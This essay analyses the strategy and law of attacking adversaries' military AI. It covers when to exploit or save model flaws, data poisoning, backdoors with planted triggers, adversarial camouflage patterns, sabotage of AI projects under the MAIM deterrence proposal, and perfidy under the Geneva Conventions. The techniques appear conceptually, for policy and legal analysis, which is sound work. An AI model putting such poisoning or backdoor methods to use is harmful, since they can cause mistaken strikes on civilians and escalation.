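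Suppose exploiting a flaw in an enemy's model is worth 20 today and would be worth 1,000 in a major war, which has a 10 percent chance of starting a year from now. If the enemy updates the model every month and each update has a 10 percent chance of removing the flaw, the flaw has a 0.9¹², or 28 percent, chance of surviving all 12 updates. Saving it is then worth 0.1 × 0.28 × 1,000 = 28, compared with 20 for using it now. If each update has a 30 percent chance of removing the flaw, its chance of surviving falls to 1.4 percent and saving it is worth only 1.4.

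Flaws in rapidly changing models are worth using early, before an update removes them, especially in Ukraine, where some models reportedly need to change every week. A flaw that comes from the sensor will last longer. If a camera can't resolve a small object from a certain height, retraining the model won't restore the missing detail, although the enemy may eventually buy a better camera.

Britain faced a similar choice in the Second World War. It had developed strips of metal foil that filled radar screens with false echoes, but held them back for more than a year, partly because Germany could copy them. It first used them over Hamburg in July 1943, with great success. Within months the Germans had new tactics and a night-fighter radar on a frequency that the existing strips did not affect.

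Goldman and Grossman describe a modern way of saving an attack, in which one side plants exploits in the other's AI infrastructure and activates them when a conflict begins. Conti's proposal for poisoning Chinese and Russian data in peacetime is similar. Both require the attacker to commit resources early and then wait, while the source remains at risk. The attacker also can't test the flaw on the live system without risking discovery, so it may enter the war with little idea of p.

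### Lohn's case against, and the case for attacking

Lohn concludes that for the United States, the benefits of attacking enemy AI "often do not outweigh the costs". The country is among those best placed to benefit from AI, so it has the most to lose if AI is insecure, and he thinks it may be wise for the United States to set an example of restraint. He also worries that attacks would alienate both the researchers whom national security officials hope to recruit and the public, which relies on the same technology.

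These harms mostly belong in R, and a planner who considers one attack at a time will tend to leave them out. If each of 100 operations slightly increases the chance that others attack American systems, no single operation looks responsible for much of the harm. But Lohn acknowledges that adversaries will decide for themselves whether to show restraint. If they would attack American AI anyway, the harm from those attacks does not count toward R.

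His argument also applies only to countries that depend heavily on AI. A state with few AI systems has much to gain from attacking an enemy that has many, and it would lose little if the enemy retaliated in kind.

Goldman and Grossman, one of whom is a strategist at the US National Security Agency, see degrading an enemy's AI as a normal part of military competition. They list poisoning its data and weakening its models among the options, but do not estimate the costs.

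An attack that doesn't look worthwhile on its own could still be justified if it helped deter adversaries from using AI weapons. Lohn suggests that attacks might keep them from fielding worrying ones, and an enemy that expects its targeting software to fail in battle may decide not to rely on it. But deterrence requires the enemy to know about the danger, while a particular flaw is most useful when the enemy doesn't know about it. An attacker could reveal one flaw to suggest that it has found others, but the enemy might simply improve its model. Fedorov has responded to competition with Russia by speeding up AI development, which suggests that a country already at war is more likely to adapt than to give AI up.

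The other benefit is forcing the enemy back to slower human analysis, and the US Navy's mine-hunting work shows roughly what that could be worth. AI that distinguishes explosives from fish traps in underwater images has helped the Navy shorten missions by two days and use 10 fewer sailors on them, according to gCaptain's *The Wartime Secretary of the Navy*. If an enemy made crews stop trusting the software, the Navy could lose much of that saving on every mission. A two-day delay in clearing a harbour might matter far more than the mines the software missed.

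Zhang and colleagues think a flood of false positives could eventually force a defender to ignore its AI. Their estimates that new software takes hours to distribute and new procedures take weeks to teach suggest that the effect could outlast the flaw. The Navy can also send new models to its drones remotely when they surface, so the technical repair could be quick. How long crews would keep checking everything by hand is uncertain, but for an attacker who wants to slow the enemy down, it may be the most important factor in whether the attack is worth its cost.

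## What risks come back on the attacker?

An attacker's own AI systems often share the weaknesses it exploits in an adversary's. Developers in rival countries start from the same published models, train them on overlapping public data and read the same research. Russian developers use Llama and Qwen, for example, and Chinese military researchers have adapted Llama. If a US team found wording that made Llama ignore part of an intelligence report, it might use that flaw against both countries. But any American system built on Llama would probably have the same flaw.

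Keeping the military version secret gives only partial protection. *Mind the Gap* points out that an enemy can study the commercial models that military ones are built on, because they are publicly available. It concludes that using such models gives opponents more ways to attack both the military systems and the defence networks that connect to them.

Two models can also share a flaw even if they weren't derived from the same earlier model. An attack designed for one model often works on another, as happened in RAND's image test. A pattern that a state designs to fool an enemy's detector therefore has some chance of fooling the state's own. Once the pattern is on a truck, the enemy can photograph it and try it out.

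Backdoors may spread in a similar way. If an attacker plants one in a model that many developers build on, the developers' models can inherit it, including civilian models and perhaps some in the attacker's own country. CSET warns that another hostile group might find the backdoor and use it. An attacker that weakens the software protecting a rival's power grid could also let in a third party, then be blamed for the blackout that party causes.

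An attacker can retrain its own models to resist a trick before using it. This can work well against a known trick, as RAND's radar experiment showed, but the attacker has to find every affected system, including those of its allies and suppliers. It also can't repair a public model without showing the enemy the repair.

### A game between two states

Assume that an attack on the other side's AI gains the attacker 3 and costs the victim 5. States A and B each decide whether to attack:

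| | B holds back | B attacks |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | A 0, B 0 | A −5, B 3 |
| A attacks | A 3, B −5 | A −2, B −2 |

Whatever B does, A does better by attacking. A gets 3 instead of 0 if B holds back, and −2 instead of −5 if B attacks. The same is true for B. Both therefore attack and get −2, although both would prefer the 0 from mutual restraint. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

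Now suppose B depends less on AI and loses only 2 when attacked. If both attack, A still ends at −2, but B ends at 3 − 2 = +1. B prefers this to mutual restraint, so it has no reason to agree to hold back. In general, a state gains from mutual restraint only if it would lose more as a victim than it gains as an attacker. B's interests could change as it adopts more AI, because its loss might then rise above 3. China may move in this direction as it brings AI into its armed forces.

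The threat of retaliation can make restraint worthwhile if the states face each other repeatedly. Suppose the contest continues after each round with probability d, and both sides attack in every later round once B discovers an attack. If B discovers it immediately, A gains 3 once and then loses 2 a round, so restraint is at least as good as attacking when d is 0.6 or more. If B takes six rounds to discover it, A gains 3 in each of those rounds, and d must be at least about 0.92. Retaliation is therefore a weak deterrent against poisoning and concealment, which victims may not notice for a long time.

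Shared flaws can also remove A's incentive to attack. If using an attack exposes A's own systems to copycats and lowers its payoff by 4, A gets −1 by attacking a peaceful B. Against a hostile B, A gets −6 by attacking and −5 by holding back. Holding back is then A's best choice whatever B does. But if A can retrain most of its systems beforehand and reduce this loss to 1, the original dilemma returns.

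### Hoffman's case for early intrusion

The game treats retaliation as another attack of the same size, but a victim may respond with something worse. Wyatt Hoffman, who wrote the CSET study, argues that machine learning could make conflict between states' hackers more dangerous because attackers and defenders would each want to enter the other's networks early.

An attacker wants access to an adversary's network to find or plant a flaw. A defender also has a reason to break in. No known defence works against every deception, and Hoffman cites a study that broke 13 proposed defences, so the defender has to choose which attacks to prepare for. The easiest way to choose is to look inside the adversary's network. The defender may even find the malware itself there, which its ordinary security software could then block everywhere without retraining.

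A state may break in purely to protect itself, but the other side sees an intruder who may have learned how to defeat its defences, which gives it a reason to break in too. Hoffman compares this to poker, where a player's best move depends on the opponent's cards, so looking at them beforehand is very tempting.

He presents this as a worst case, which assumes that automated network defences become good enough for states to rely on and that the weaknesses researchers knew about in 2021 persist. He thinks better science would only partly remove the danger, because if models became robust, defenders would have less need to spy but attackers would have more reason to sabotage models during development.

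### Does the argument extend to targeting?

Hoffman writes about software that protects computer networks, and suggests only in closing that the same incentives might apply to other strategic uses. Targeting differs in how often an attacker can try. Hoffman notes that engagements with autonomous weapons may be "episodic", while hackers can probe a network again and again. He cites Sven Krasser of the security company CrowdStrike, who calculated that an attacker has a better than 99 percent chance of getting past a system that stops 99 percent of attacks if given 500 tries, but only about a 5 percent chance with five.

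When an attacker gets fewer tries against a targeting model, the model is easier to defend, but a stolen copy is also more valuable because the attacker can't practise on the original. Hoffman's argument about offence therefore extends fairly well to an attacker who wants to cause a specific error or plant a backdoor. It is weaker for crude concealment, where a stolen copy helps less, and for models aboard drones, because an army can get those by capturing a drone instead of hacking.

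The defensive half applies less well. Network defenders may not see new malware until it arrives, but an army can photograph tyres on a bomber or stripes on a truck and retrain its detector on the pictures. It would need to spy mainly before a war, when the enemy is keeping its best patterns in storage. Backdoors are an exception, because their triggers may stay hidden until the day of the attack, and the defender may be able to learn of them only from the attacker's own files. States competing over targeting software will probably intrude more to prepare attacks than to protect themselves.

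### An intrusion that looks like preparation for attack

A state that finds an intruder on the servers where it trains its models can rarely tell whether the intruder came to spy or to prepare an attack, because an intruder would copy the model for either purpose. Hoffman adds that the victim cannot quickly find out whether the intruder discovered a fatal flaw. If the victim discovers a months-old intrusion during a crisis, it could look like the start of a war.

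How alarmed the victim should be depends on how common such spying is. Suppose it sees a 10 percent chance that its rival is about to attack, and a rival planning an attack would enter these servers 90 percent of the time. If rivals with no such plans also get in 60 percent of the time, finding an intruder raises the chance of attack only to about 14 percent. If they get in just 5 percent of the time, it rises to 67 percent. Routine spying makes each intrusion less alarming, but it also gives each side more of the access it would need for an attack.

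In a crisis, the side that has already broken in also faces pressure to use the flaw it has found, because the enemy's next update may remove it. Hoffman calls this a "use it or lose it" dilemma. He thinks a defender that discovers a serious flaw in its own system may face similar pressure to strike before the enemy can exploit it.

The record so far is more reassuring, since states' cyber operations have rarely provoked a forceful response. Some scholars think these operations can relieve tension by giving governments a way to respond without a physical attack. Black-box attacks may also take too long to prepare to serve as immediate retaliation. But Hoffman cites Jason Healey and Robert Jervis, who find that cyber competition has steadily intensified over three decades and may work differently in a crisis. The record also includes few, if any, cases in which a nuclear power found a rival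 inside its targeting software during a military confrontation, so it is weak evidence of how a nuclear power would respond.

### Strikes on the wrong target

An attacker who makes an enemy's software misidentify things may not be able to choose what the enemy then hits. If tampering had led people to approve a wrong target in 1 percent of the 13,000 US strikes in the war with Iran, 130 strikes would have hit the wrong place. Some might have hit the attacker's own civilians, or a neutral country, which might then have joined the war.

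During that war, American forces prepared to intercept and board a Chinese ship in the Middle East because of a false intelligence report. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, CNN, 2026) says the report described the ship as carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* (Biddle, 2026) reports that an analyst at US Special Operations Command had used a large language model to produce it. Officials discovered the mistake shortly before the planned operation, according to *AI-generated false intelligence nearly triggered US operation against Chinese ship* (Geo News, 2026).

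Nobody has suggested that an enemy caused the error. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) attributes it to the analyst, who misidentified the cargo, and notes that CNN's account rests on four anonymous sources. Biddle writes that the incident could have led to human extinction, which goes far beyond what happened, since officials cancelled the boarding. The incident does show that a false report can get far through the military system before anyone catches it. An enemy that planted false shipping records could cause a similar report, but might not be able to control whose ship it described.

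People may be especially likely to miss a planted error that fits what they already believe. IAPS lists this confirmation bias alongside automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output without checking it. IAPS also warns that a backdoor could make a model target allied forces. An attacker might welcome such a strike, but not if the allies concluded that it was deliberate.

US officials have begun to worry about the cumulative effect. In August, a special operations leader warned that deception with AI makes a large conflict more likely (Tucker 2026, *AI-enabled deception threatens future operations, raises chances of large conflict*).

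### Nuclear warning and nuclear decisions

It is most dangerous to deceive software that tells a government whether it is under nuclear attack, because that government could retaliate against the deceiver. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, argue that faster warfare will leave less time for decisions and could lead states to delegate some launch decisions to AI. Several nuclear powers have given assurances that they won't do this. But the Soviet "dead hand" system is a precedent for automating a launch, and Rendall and colleagues think automation might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground. They also point to extensive evidence that adversaries can manipulate advanced AI, and fear that leaders who don't understand this will rely too much on AI.

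Governments can protect themselves against false alarms by requiring a second, independent system to confirm any alarm. In an invented example, two systems each give a false alarm in one minute out of 100,000, or about five times a year. If their errors are independent, both will give a false alarm in the same minute only about once in 19,000 years. But if they run on related models and the second repeats half of the first's errors, the government will see two or three confirmed false alarms every year. An attacker who finds an input that fools both systems, or a developer who builds both from one base model, can therefore remove most of this protection.

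Software that recommends a response is another danger. IAPS reports that in simulated nuclear crises, leading language models showed a strong bias towards escalation when time was short. An enemy who fed such a model false evidence of an attack would push it further towards escalation.

Secret attacks can also cause a war by hiding which side would win. If A has corrupted B's targeting software, A may put its own chance of victory at 70 percent, while B, unaware of the attack, puts its own at 60 percent. The estimates add up to 130 percent, and each side has a reason to stand firm. A might prefer B to back down, but A can't show B how weak B is without also revealing what B needs to repair. Rendall and colleagues describe this danger of a state entering a confrontation when it is already compromised.

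Deceiving AI that searches for nuclear weapons could make nuclear war less likely. Some analysts fear that AI will find submarines and mobile missile launchers, which would allow a state to destroy an enemy's nuclear forces before they could retaliate. In the debate that Rendall and colleagues review, the political scientist James Fearon argues that countermeasures would defeat such a search, even by a superhuman AI. Decoys that hide nuclear launchers from a rival's detectors would then make a state safer and give it less reason to fire early. Deceiving the software that warns the rival of an attack, however, puts the state in great danger.

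### Would distrust make commanders more careful?

Nobody seems to have measured how suspected tampering affects commanders' decisions. It might make them more cautious, because commanders who know that an enemy may have tampered with their software have reason to wait, look for other evidence and hesitate to open fire. The cancelled boarding of the Chinese ship partly fits this view, since someone checked the report in time. PLA Daily's proposal to train officers to override bad advice also fits it.

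Whether doubt leads to caution depends on which mistake the commander fears more. If p is the chance that a warning is true, it makes sense to act on it when

p > W / (W + M)

where W is the cost of acting on a false warning and M the cost of ignoring a true one. For a suspicious cargo ship, the two costs might be equal, so the threshold is 50 percent. A commander whose trust in the report falls from 90 to 40 percent will hold back. If ignoring a true warning would be nine times as costly, as it might be for an air defence crew under missile attack, the threshold is 10 percent. The same loss of trust then changes nothing.

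Commanders may also stop trusting their software when it reports no attack. If they think there is a 1 percent chance that an attack is under way, and the software misses only 1 percent of attacks, the lack of a warning lowers the chance to about 0.01 percent. If they suspect that an enemy has made the software miss half of all attacks, the lack of a warning lowers the chance only to 0.5 percent, which is 50 times as high. They may then put forces on alert over a threat that reliable software would have ruled out, and the other side will see the alert.

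Distrust therefore probably reduces the risk of mistaken attacks in slow operations where waiting does little harm. It is much less reliable in a fast crisis, and it has no effect when the tampering stays secret.

### Deterring AI projects by threatening sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose using the fear of sabotage to deter states from making an aggressive bid to dominate others with superintelligence, AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. They expect such a bid to provoke rivals into sabotaging the project. They call this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of nuclear strategy. Their proposal concerns projects to build superintelligence, not software that is already finding targets.

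Some of the proposed methods resemble those used in attacks on military AI. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) gives the example of corrupting a training run. Others go much further, up to missile strikes on data centres. The proposal uses the risk that an attack will provoke a response, otherwise a drawback, as part of a system of threats. The proposal's value therefore depends on whether states would believe those threats and could control what followed.

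Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, doubt that threats of sabotage would deter states from advancing their AI. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, but AI improves gradually, so a state could keep advancing by steps too small to justify a strike. A strike might fail, or the victim might rebuild. It could also provoke severe retaliation. The 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack, so China's leaders might decide they would rather risk American domination than nuclear war.

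Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that critics rely too heavily on the nuclear comparison. MAIM calls for stopping a project before it succeeds, so it doesn't require forces that survive a first strike, or even proof of who carried out the sabotage. They name AI systems doing AI research entirely by themselves as one clear danger sign. They also argue that vague limits can deter, since no one has taken down the US power grid even though Washington has never specified which cyberattacks would bring a nuclear response.

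Researchers at RAND raised a harder problem. Iskander Rehman and colleagues, whom Hendrycks and Khoja quote, point out that a state which stops its project loses the project, and that is also roughly what it loses if a rival sabotages it. It might as well keep going. If success is worth V, sabotage works with probability m, and sabotage costs the state K beyond the lost project, continuing is worthwhile whenever

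(1 − m) × V > m × K

With V at 100 and m at 0.8, K must exceed 25 for the threat to deter anyone. With K at zero, continuing is worthwhile unless sabotage is certain to work. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat would still slow a determined state by forcing it to spend heavily on protection, and that rivals could escalate. Both make continuing less attractive, but escalation does so by increasing the danger of war.

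A game-theory paper, *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), gives a formal reason why ordinary deterrence may be missing from this race. In its nuclear model, a state strikes first only if it values the result at more than

(I + (1 − π) × D) / π

where I is the cost of striking, D the damage from retaliation, and π the chance of destroying the enemy's weapons before they can retaliate. With I at 10 and π at 0.5, doubling D from 1,000 to 2,000 raises the threshold from 1,020 to 2,020, so more terrible weapons make states more cautious. In its model of a race to build AI as capable as people, D has no effect on the decision, because a state that waits does nothing to reduce the chance of catastrophe. MAIM would supply the missing penalty, if states found the threat credible.

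In *Refining MAIM*, David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute says such plans rely on a key assumption, that rivals can see progress and interrupt it before anyone builds smarter-than-human AI. Hendrycks and Khoja report his worry that automated research could produce such AI within days or weeks, but reply that most projections allow months or years. If Abecassis is right, rivals would have to strike on early and uncertain evidence. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war over activity that looks harmless, though they think either might take the risk if a rival's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself.

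Even a working system of threats would leave the projects exposed to criminals and terrorists. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* says that security would have to be strong enough to keep these groups out, yet weak enough for rival states to see in and sabotage the projects. That balance would be hard to achieve, especially as hackers improve. Stronger security could also make matters worse. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), by two of Rendall's co-authors, warns that if projects become very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, only the threat of missile strikes will remain.

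Two RAND proposals would rely on resilience instead. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes making the US AI industry better able to survive an attack, so that rivals have less to gain from one. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* combines resilience with mutual restraint and assurance. But Hendrycks and Khoja fear that a rival that can neither see nor stop a heavily protected project may panic and attack early. Protection is more likely to calm a rival that fears sabotage than one that fears being overtaken, which it may frighten instead.

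## What does international law allow?

Most ways of deceiving an enemy's AI in wartime are lawful. The main treaty, Additional Protocol I of 1977 to the Geneva Conventions, permits ruses, which are acts that mislead an enemy without breaking the law of war. CCDCOE's *Perfidy and ruses of war*, a legal reference from a NATO-affiliated research centre, lists camouflage, decoys, mock operations and misinformation as examples. Striped trucks, tyres on bombers and radar reflectors would qualify. The United States and Israel have not joined the Protocol, but its core rules for protecting civilians bind every state as customary law.

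### Perfidy and protected emblems

A ruse becomes perfidy when it abuses the enemy's respect for the law. Article 37 of the Protocol forbids killing, injuring or capturing an enemy by leading him to believe that the law protects someone, with intent to betray that trust. The classic example is a soldier who pretends to surrender and then shoots. The United States reads the rule more narrowly, and its military manual suggests that feigning protection to capture someone may be lawful.

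*AI-on-AI Perfidy and the Law of Armed Conflict* (2026), published by the Lieber Institute, a research centre at the US Military Academy, gives an example in which machines deceive other machines. A convoy of unmanned vehicles transmits humanitarian codes and moves like a medical evacuation. The enemy's software classifies it as medical and withholds fire, and the convoy then launches drones that kill the defenders. If a person had read the codes, this would plainly be perfidy. But Article 37 requires the adversary to "believe" something, and software only computes a probability.

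Jonathan Kwik, a researcher at the Asser Institute in The Hague, has argued both sides of this question. In *Is wearing these sunglasses an attack?* (2024), he preferred to read the rule against perfidy as covering only the deception of people, though he thought the case for perfidy was stronger if a false label led a human operator to cancel a strike. In the 2026 article, he, Samuel White and Dora Velenczei argue that deceiving a machine is enough if the machine makes a decision on a person's behalf. Otherwise, an army whose software reliably spared ambulances would be the easiest to ambush, and would have a reason to make its software less careful. This reading fits the rule's purpose better, but it stretches a text written with people in mind.

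Intent is also harder to establish, because the deceiver may not know how the enemy's software classifies what it detects. The Lieber Institute's *Anti-AI Countermeasures in Warfare* (2024) describes a hypothetical case in which soldiers wear sunglasses that make an autonomous tank classify them as Red Cross staff. The soldiers' own side can see that the tank doesn't shoot, but not how it classified them.

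The rule on protected emblems is stricter. The Lieber Institute's *Can AI Teach Itself to Abuse IHL-Protected Indicators?* (2025) explains that improper use of the red cross is a breach even if it deceives nobody and wasn't meant to. An army that paints a red cross on an ammunition truck so that drones won't attack it breaks the law, whether or not a person sees the truck. The law is less clear about what counts as an emblem when only software can read it. A pattern that looks like noise to people but makes a detector report an ambulance doesn't display a red cross in any ordinary sense. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) is developing an authenticated digital emblem, which would at least be much harder to imitate.

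Posing as a civilian is less restricted than using an emblem. According to the same 2025 article, a military may disguise its computer network as a civilian one if the purpose is purely defensive, because the prohibition mainly covers disguises used to kill, injure or capture.

### When does deceiving a machine become an attack?

In the law of war, an attack is an act of violence against the adversary, a much narrower definition than the one used in computer security. An attacker must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military and to reduce harm to civilians. It must also call off the attack if the expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the military advantage. In a military operation short of an attack, a force must still take constant care to spare civilians, but it doesn't have to weigh civilian harm against military advantage.

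A sticker is not violent, but most lawyers now judge an operation by its effects. One national position in CCDCOE's *Attack (international humanitarian law)* gives the example of disabling a military air traffic control system, which can foreseeably kill people. If a sticker makes an enemy gun fire at the wrong thing, however, either the gun's owner or the person who placed the sticker could be the attacker. Kwik's answer depends on what the deceiver intended and could foresee:

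| What the deceiver wants the enemy's system to do | Is the deception itself an attack? |
|---|---|
| Hit the enemy's own forces | Yes |
| Hit civilians | Yes |
| Waste fire on anything other than the deceiver's forces | If the harm is reasonably foreseeable |
| Make errors of any kind | If the harm is reasonably foreseeable |
| Miss real targets | Usually not |

Kwik builds on a 2020 manual by an international group of legal experts, but holds the deceiver responsible more often. Under the manual, responsibility passes to a deceiver who chooses what the enemy's weapon hits, or who intends it to strike civilians or strike indiscriminately. A deceiver who merely foresees indiscriminate strikes may breach only the lesser duty of care. Kwik thinks foreseeing them should be enough to transfer responsibility, because the weapon's owner often can't detect the manipulation in time. If the deceiver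 had no duty to weigh the danger to civilians, there might be nobody who would.

### A pattern that hides a tank

Painting a tank with a pattern that makes an enemy drone's detector miss it is a ruse. Under Kwik's scheme it is usually not an attack, because it makes the drone less violent. He accepts that some lawyers might call it an attack if it seriously weakened the enemy's military capacity. That would make little practical difference, since hiding a tank adds little danger for civilians. If the drone destroys a tractor instead, the side operating the drone is responsible for that strike and for the checks that should have preceded it.

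The answer could change if the detector labelled the tank a civilian bus and the tank's crew then killed soldiers relying on the detector. On the broader reading of Article 37, a designer who wanted that label to set up the ambush may have committed perfidy. A designer who only wanted the detector to stop reporting a tank would lack the necessary intent, even if the paint looked the same. If the tank simply drove away, Article 37 would not apply, because nobody was killed, injured or captured.

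An army could also protect a target by making the enemy's software detect civilians who aren't there, such as dozens of people on the roof of a command post. Kwik's first instinct is that this is not human shielding, because it puts no real civilians in danger, but he thinks lawyers could reasonably argue either way.

### Civilian vehicles that look like tanks

The second case, making civilian objects look military, is the most dangerous for civilians. In 2017, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology 3D-printed a turtle that Google's image classifier labelled a rifle with about 90 percent confidence. Kwik imagines an army handing out such turtles at a market so that an occupier's automatic guns will shoot the shoppers. Similarly, an army might put patterns on buses to make the enemy's detector identify them as tanks.

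If the army wants the enemy to kill the passengers, Kwik would treat the use of the patterns as an attack on civilians, and potentially a war crime. Lawyers disagree more if it only wants the enemy to waste missiles. William Boothby, a specialist in weapons law whom Kwik cites, would call that a parry, which turns violence away from its intended target without choosing a new one, and so does not make the deceiver the attacker. Kwik would still call it an attack if harm to civilians was foreseeable. An army that makes 200 buses look like tanks can foresee such harm even if it can't predict which buses the enemy will hit. If the enemy fires at 5 percent of them, for example, it will fire at ten buses.

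The answer may also depend on whose civilians are on the buses. CCDCOE's *Scenario 27* considers a state that hacks an incoming missile. If the state redirects the missile into a neighbourhood in the enemy's country, it has launched an attack of its own. *The redirection of attacks by defending forces* (van Benthem, 2021) also treats sending a missile back as an attack. But CCDCOE concludes that steering the missile into a neighbourhood under the state's own control is not legally an attack, because it is not directed "against the adversary". The state would instead violate the residents' right to life under human rights law.

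By the same reasoning, an army that put the patterns on its own country's buses would not be the attacker. Kwik's scheme doesn't make this distinction. Britain did something comparable in the Second World War, when its false intelligence reports led Germany to bomb civilian neighbourhoods instead of the intended targets. Under CCDCOE's approach, an army could still be condemned for deliberately sacrificing civilians, but it would not owe them the specific duties of an attacker.

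The drone's operator also remains responsible for checking the target, whatever the other side has done. This duty is easier to meet when a pattern fools only software, because a person who looks at the picture will see a bus. An operator who had time to look and didn't would have a weak defence. Kwik would hold the operator's side responsible only for deceptions it could foresee and identify, which might excuse the owners of a fully automatic gun if they had tested it carefully.

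### A poisoned model that strikes a hospital

In the third case, an army corrupts the data an enemy uses to train a targeting model. Months later, the model marks a hospital as a headquarters, and the enemy bombs it. As the attacker, the enemy had to verify the target. The ICRC stresses that the law's protection of medical services also applies to cyber operations, so the army that corrupted the data has duties towards the hospital too.

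Whether the attacker broke the law depends on what checks it made. CCDCOE considers a similar case, in which a state aims a missile at civilians because of flawed intelligence. A simple error of judgement would not breach the duty to verify, but a state that could have identified the target precisely but did not may be in breach, even if it honestly believed the target was military. An army that trained its model on unvetted images from the internet would be easier to blame than one that checked its data but missed a sophisticated backdoor.

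Kwik thinks the poisoning itself will usually not be an attack, because the poisoner can't foresee when, where or even whether the enemy will use the model. The delay before any use also gives the enemy a chance to test the model. The poisoner may still have breached its duty of constant care. The situation is different if the poison is a backdoor and the poisoner later displays the trigger beside the hospital. The poisoner then controls the time and place of the error, and Kwik would infer from the design that the poisoner almost certainly wanted the result.

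Responsibility is harder to assign when a person approved the strike. In his 2024 article for the Lieber Institute, Kwik asks whether the operator acted reasonably in following the corrupted advice, and whether the poisoner could have foreseen that the operator would follow it. Both sides could have broken the law. But if the operator's side took every reasonable precaution and the poisoner could not have foreseen the strike that killed the hospital's patients, it may be that neither did.

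Timing may create another gap, because the law of war applies only during armed conflict. A state that poisoned a rival's data in peacetime could argue that it owed the hospital's patients no duty under that law when it acted, though it could not argue this about a trigger it used during the war.

Any of these versions would be difficult to prove. The owner is probably the only party that can examine the model after the strike, so Kwik urges owners to keep good records. The owner also has an obvious interest in blaming its own careless training on an enemy.

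### Does the law protect data?

The law of war protects civilian "objects", which lawyers have traditionally understood as visible and tangible things. *International Humanitarian Law and Cyber Operations* (Biggio and Kastelic, 2026), a study for the UN's disarmament research institute, found that only 11 states had addressed whether data counts as an object. Seven, including France and Germany, said it does. Israel and Denmark said it does not, and two others wanted further study.

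The dispute over whether data is an object makes little difference to a classified collection of tank photographs. If it is, the collection is a military objective and therefore a lawful target, and if it isn't, the collection has no protection as an object.

The disagreement over when the rules on attacks protect data matters much more for maps, phone-location records and other data that civilians also use. On the majority view, an army may not attack civilian data unless that data makes an effective contribution to military action and corrupting it offers a definite advantage. Israel and Denmark hold that an operation against data counts as an attack only if it may foreseeably harm people or physical objects. On their view, an army that falsified a population register to mislead enemy software might escape the rules on attacks, unless it could foresee harm, for example from food aid going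 to the wrong place.

States also disagree about when overloading an enemy's computers counts as an attack. Biggio and Kastelic found 24 states that had discussed what counts as an attack. Twelve would include at least some operations that cause no physical damage, six leaned towards requiring physical harm or something equivalent, and six were undecided. Suppose an army overloads a cloud server that runs both a targeting system and a hospital's appointment system. If loss of function counts as an attack, the army must weigh the disruption to the hospital. Otherwise, the rules on attacks apply only if the army can expect death, injury or physical damage, perhaps because patients will miss urgent treatment.

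### Testing a weapon that can be fooled

Article 36 of the Protocol requires a state to determine, before adopting a new weapon, whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Reviewers must ask whether troops can use the weapon as intended while distinguishing military targets from civilian ones and avoiding excessive civilian harm, but the law doesn't require that the weapon never err.

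The Protocol doesn't say how to test for adversarial patterns. Boothby argues that states must do everything feasible to keep systems robust against known kinds of interference that would make their use indiscriminate. This would mean testing the weapon against known attacks, checking where its training data came from, and finding out what it does when fooled. The type of failure matters because a detector that labels buses as tanks is a bigger legal problem than one that misses tanks.

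Ordinary accuracy tests can't show whether a detector will withstand an enemy's attempts to fool it. If it makes no mistakes in 300 randomly chosen scenes, the testers can be about 95 percent confident that its error rate in such scenes is below 1 percent. But an enemy won't choose scenes at random, and needs only one pattern that fools the detector. Musser and colleagues warn that testing all the inputs a model might receive is difficult, and that retraining a model to remove a flaw may make it worse at its normal work.

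A reviewer could therefore approve a poisoned model in good faith, as Kwik notes. Commanders may rely on the review, but they must act if they see signs in the field that an enemy has compromised the weapon. Frequent retraining also complicates reviews, because last month's review may describe a model that the army no longer uses. An army that updates its models weekly would need at least a standard set of tests to repeat on each version.

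The reviewers can also limit how troops use the weapon. *The Weapon that Mistook a School Bus for an Ostrich* (Amoroso, Garcia and Tamburrini, 2022) discusses people as "fail-safe" actors who can guard against such errors. Where nobody has time to check each target, a state could restrict the weapon to places without civilians, such as open sea. CCDCOE suggests that the duty to take precautions may also include securing weapons against hackers, but acknowledges that states have not explicitly accepted this.

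### Spying and sabotage in peacetime

Copying an enemy's model is easier to justify than corrupting it. Biggio and Kastelic note that a state may direct cyber espionage at civilians even in war, so an army could steal a model from a private company without making an unlawful attack.

In peacetime, international law does not generally prohibit espionage itself, although states punish foreign spies under their own laws. The method can still be unlawful, for instance if the intruder damages the server while copying the weights. Domestic law seems to cover such intrusions. Musser and colleagues concluded in 2023 that the United States did not need to amend its anti-hacking laws specifically for attacks on AI.

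Sabotage is more likely to breach international law. Many states hold that a cyber operation violates another state's sovereignty if it causes damage there or interferes with a government function such as defence. On that view, breaking into a defence ministry's network to alter its training images would probably be unlawful. Britain, however, does not accept sovereignty as a separate rule that a cyber operation can break. Leaving tampered images on a public website is a harder case even for states that accept the rule, because the saboteur enters no foreign network and the developer collects the images voluntarily.

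The rule against intervention forbids a state to coerce another over matters that the other may decide for itself, including defence policy. Secret poisoning is hard to classify as coercion, because a government that doesn't know about it feels no pressure to change its policy. Some lawyers would argue that taking away a state's control over its own defences is still coercive. A threat to sabotage a rival's AI project unless the rival stops, as in the MAIM proposal, is more clearly coercive.

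If the sabotage killed people or caused serious destruction, it could also count as a use of force, which the UN Charter prohibits except in self-defence or with the Security Council's authorisation. Conti relies on US covert action law for his plan to poison Chinese and Russian data, but approval under that law would not make the operation legal under international law.

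## Could states agree to limit attacks on military AI?

States might agree on a few narrow limits, such as leaving each other's nuclear warning systems alone, but a general ban on attacking military AI is unlikely. A state that depends less on AI than its rival may gain from attacks even if the rival retaliates, so it would want something in exchange for giving them up. Even two states with equal interests would find it hard to trade away their methods of attack.

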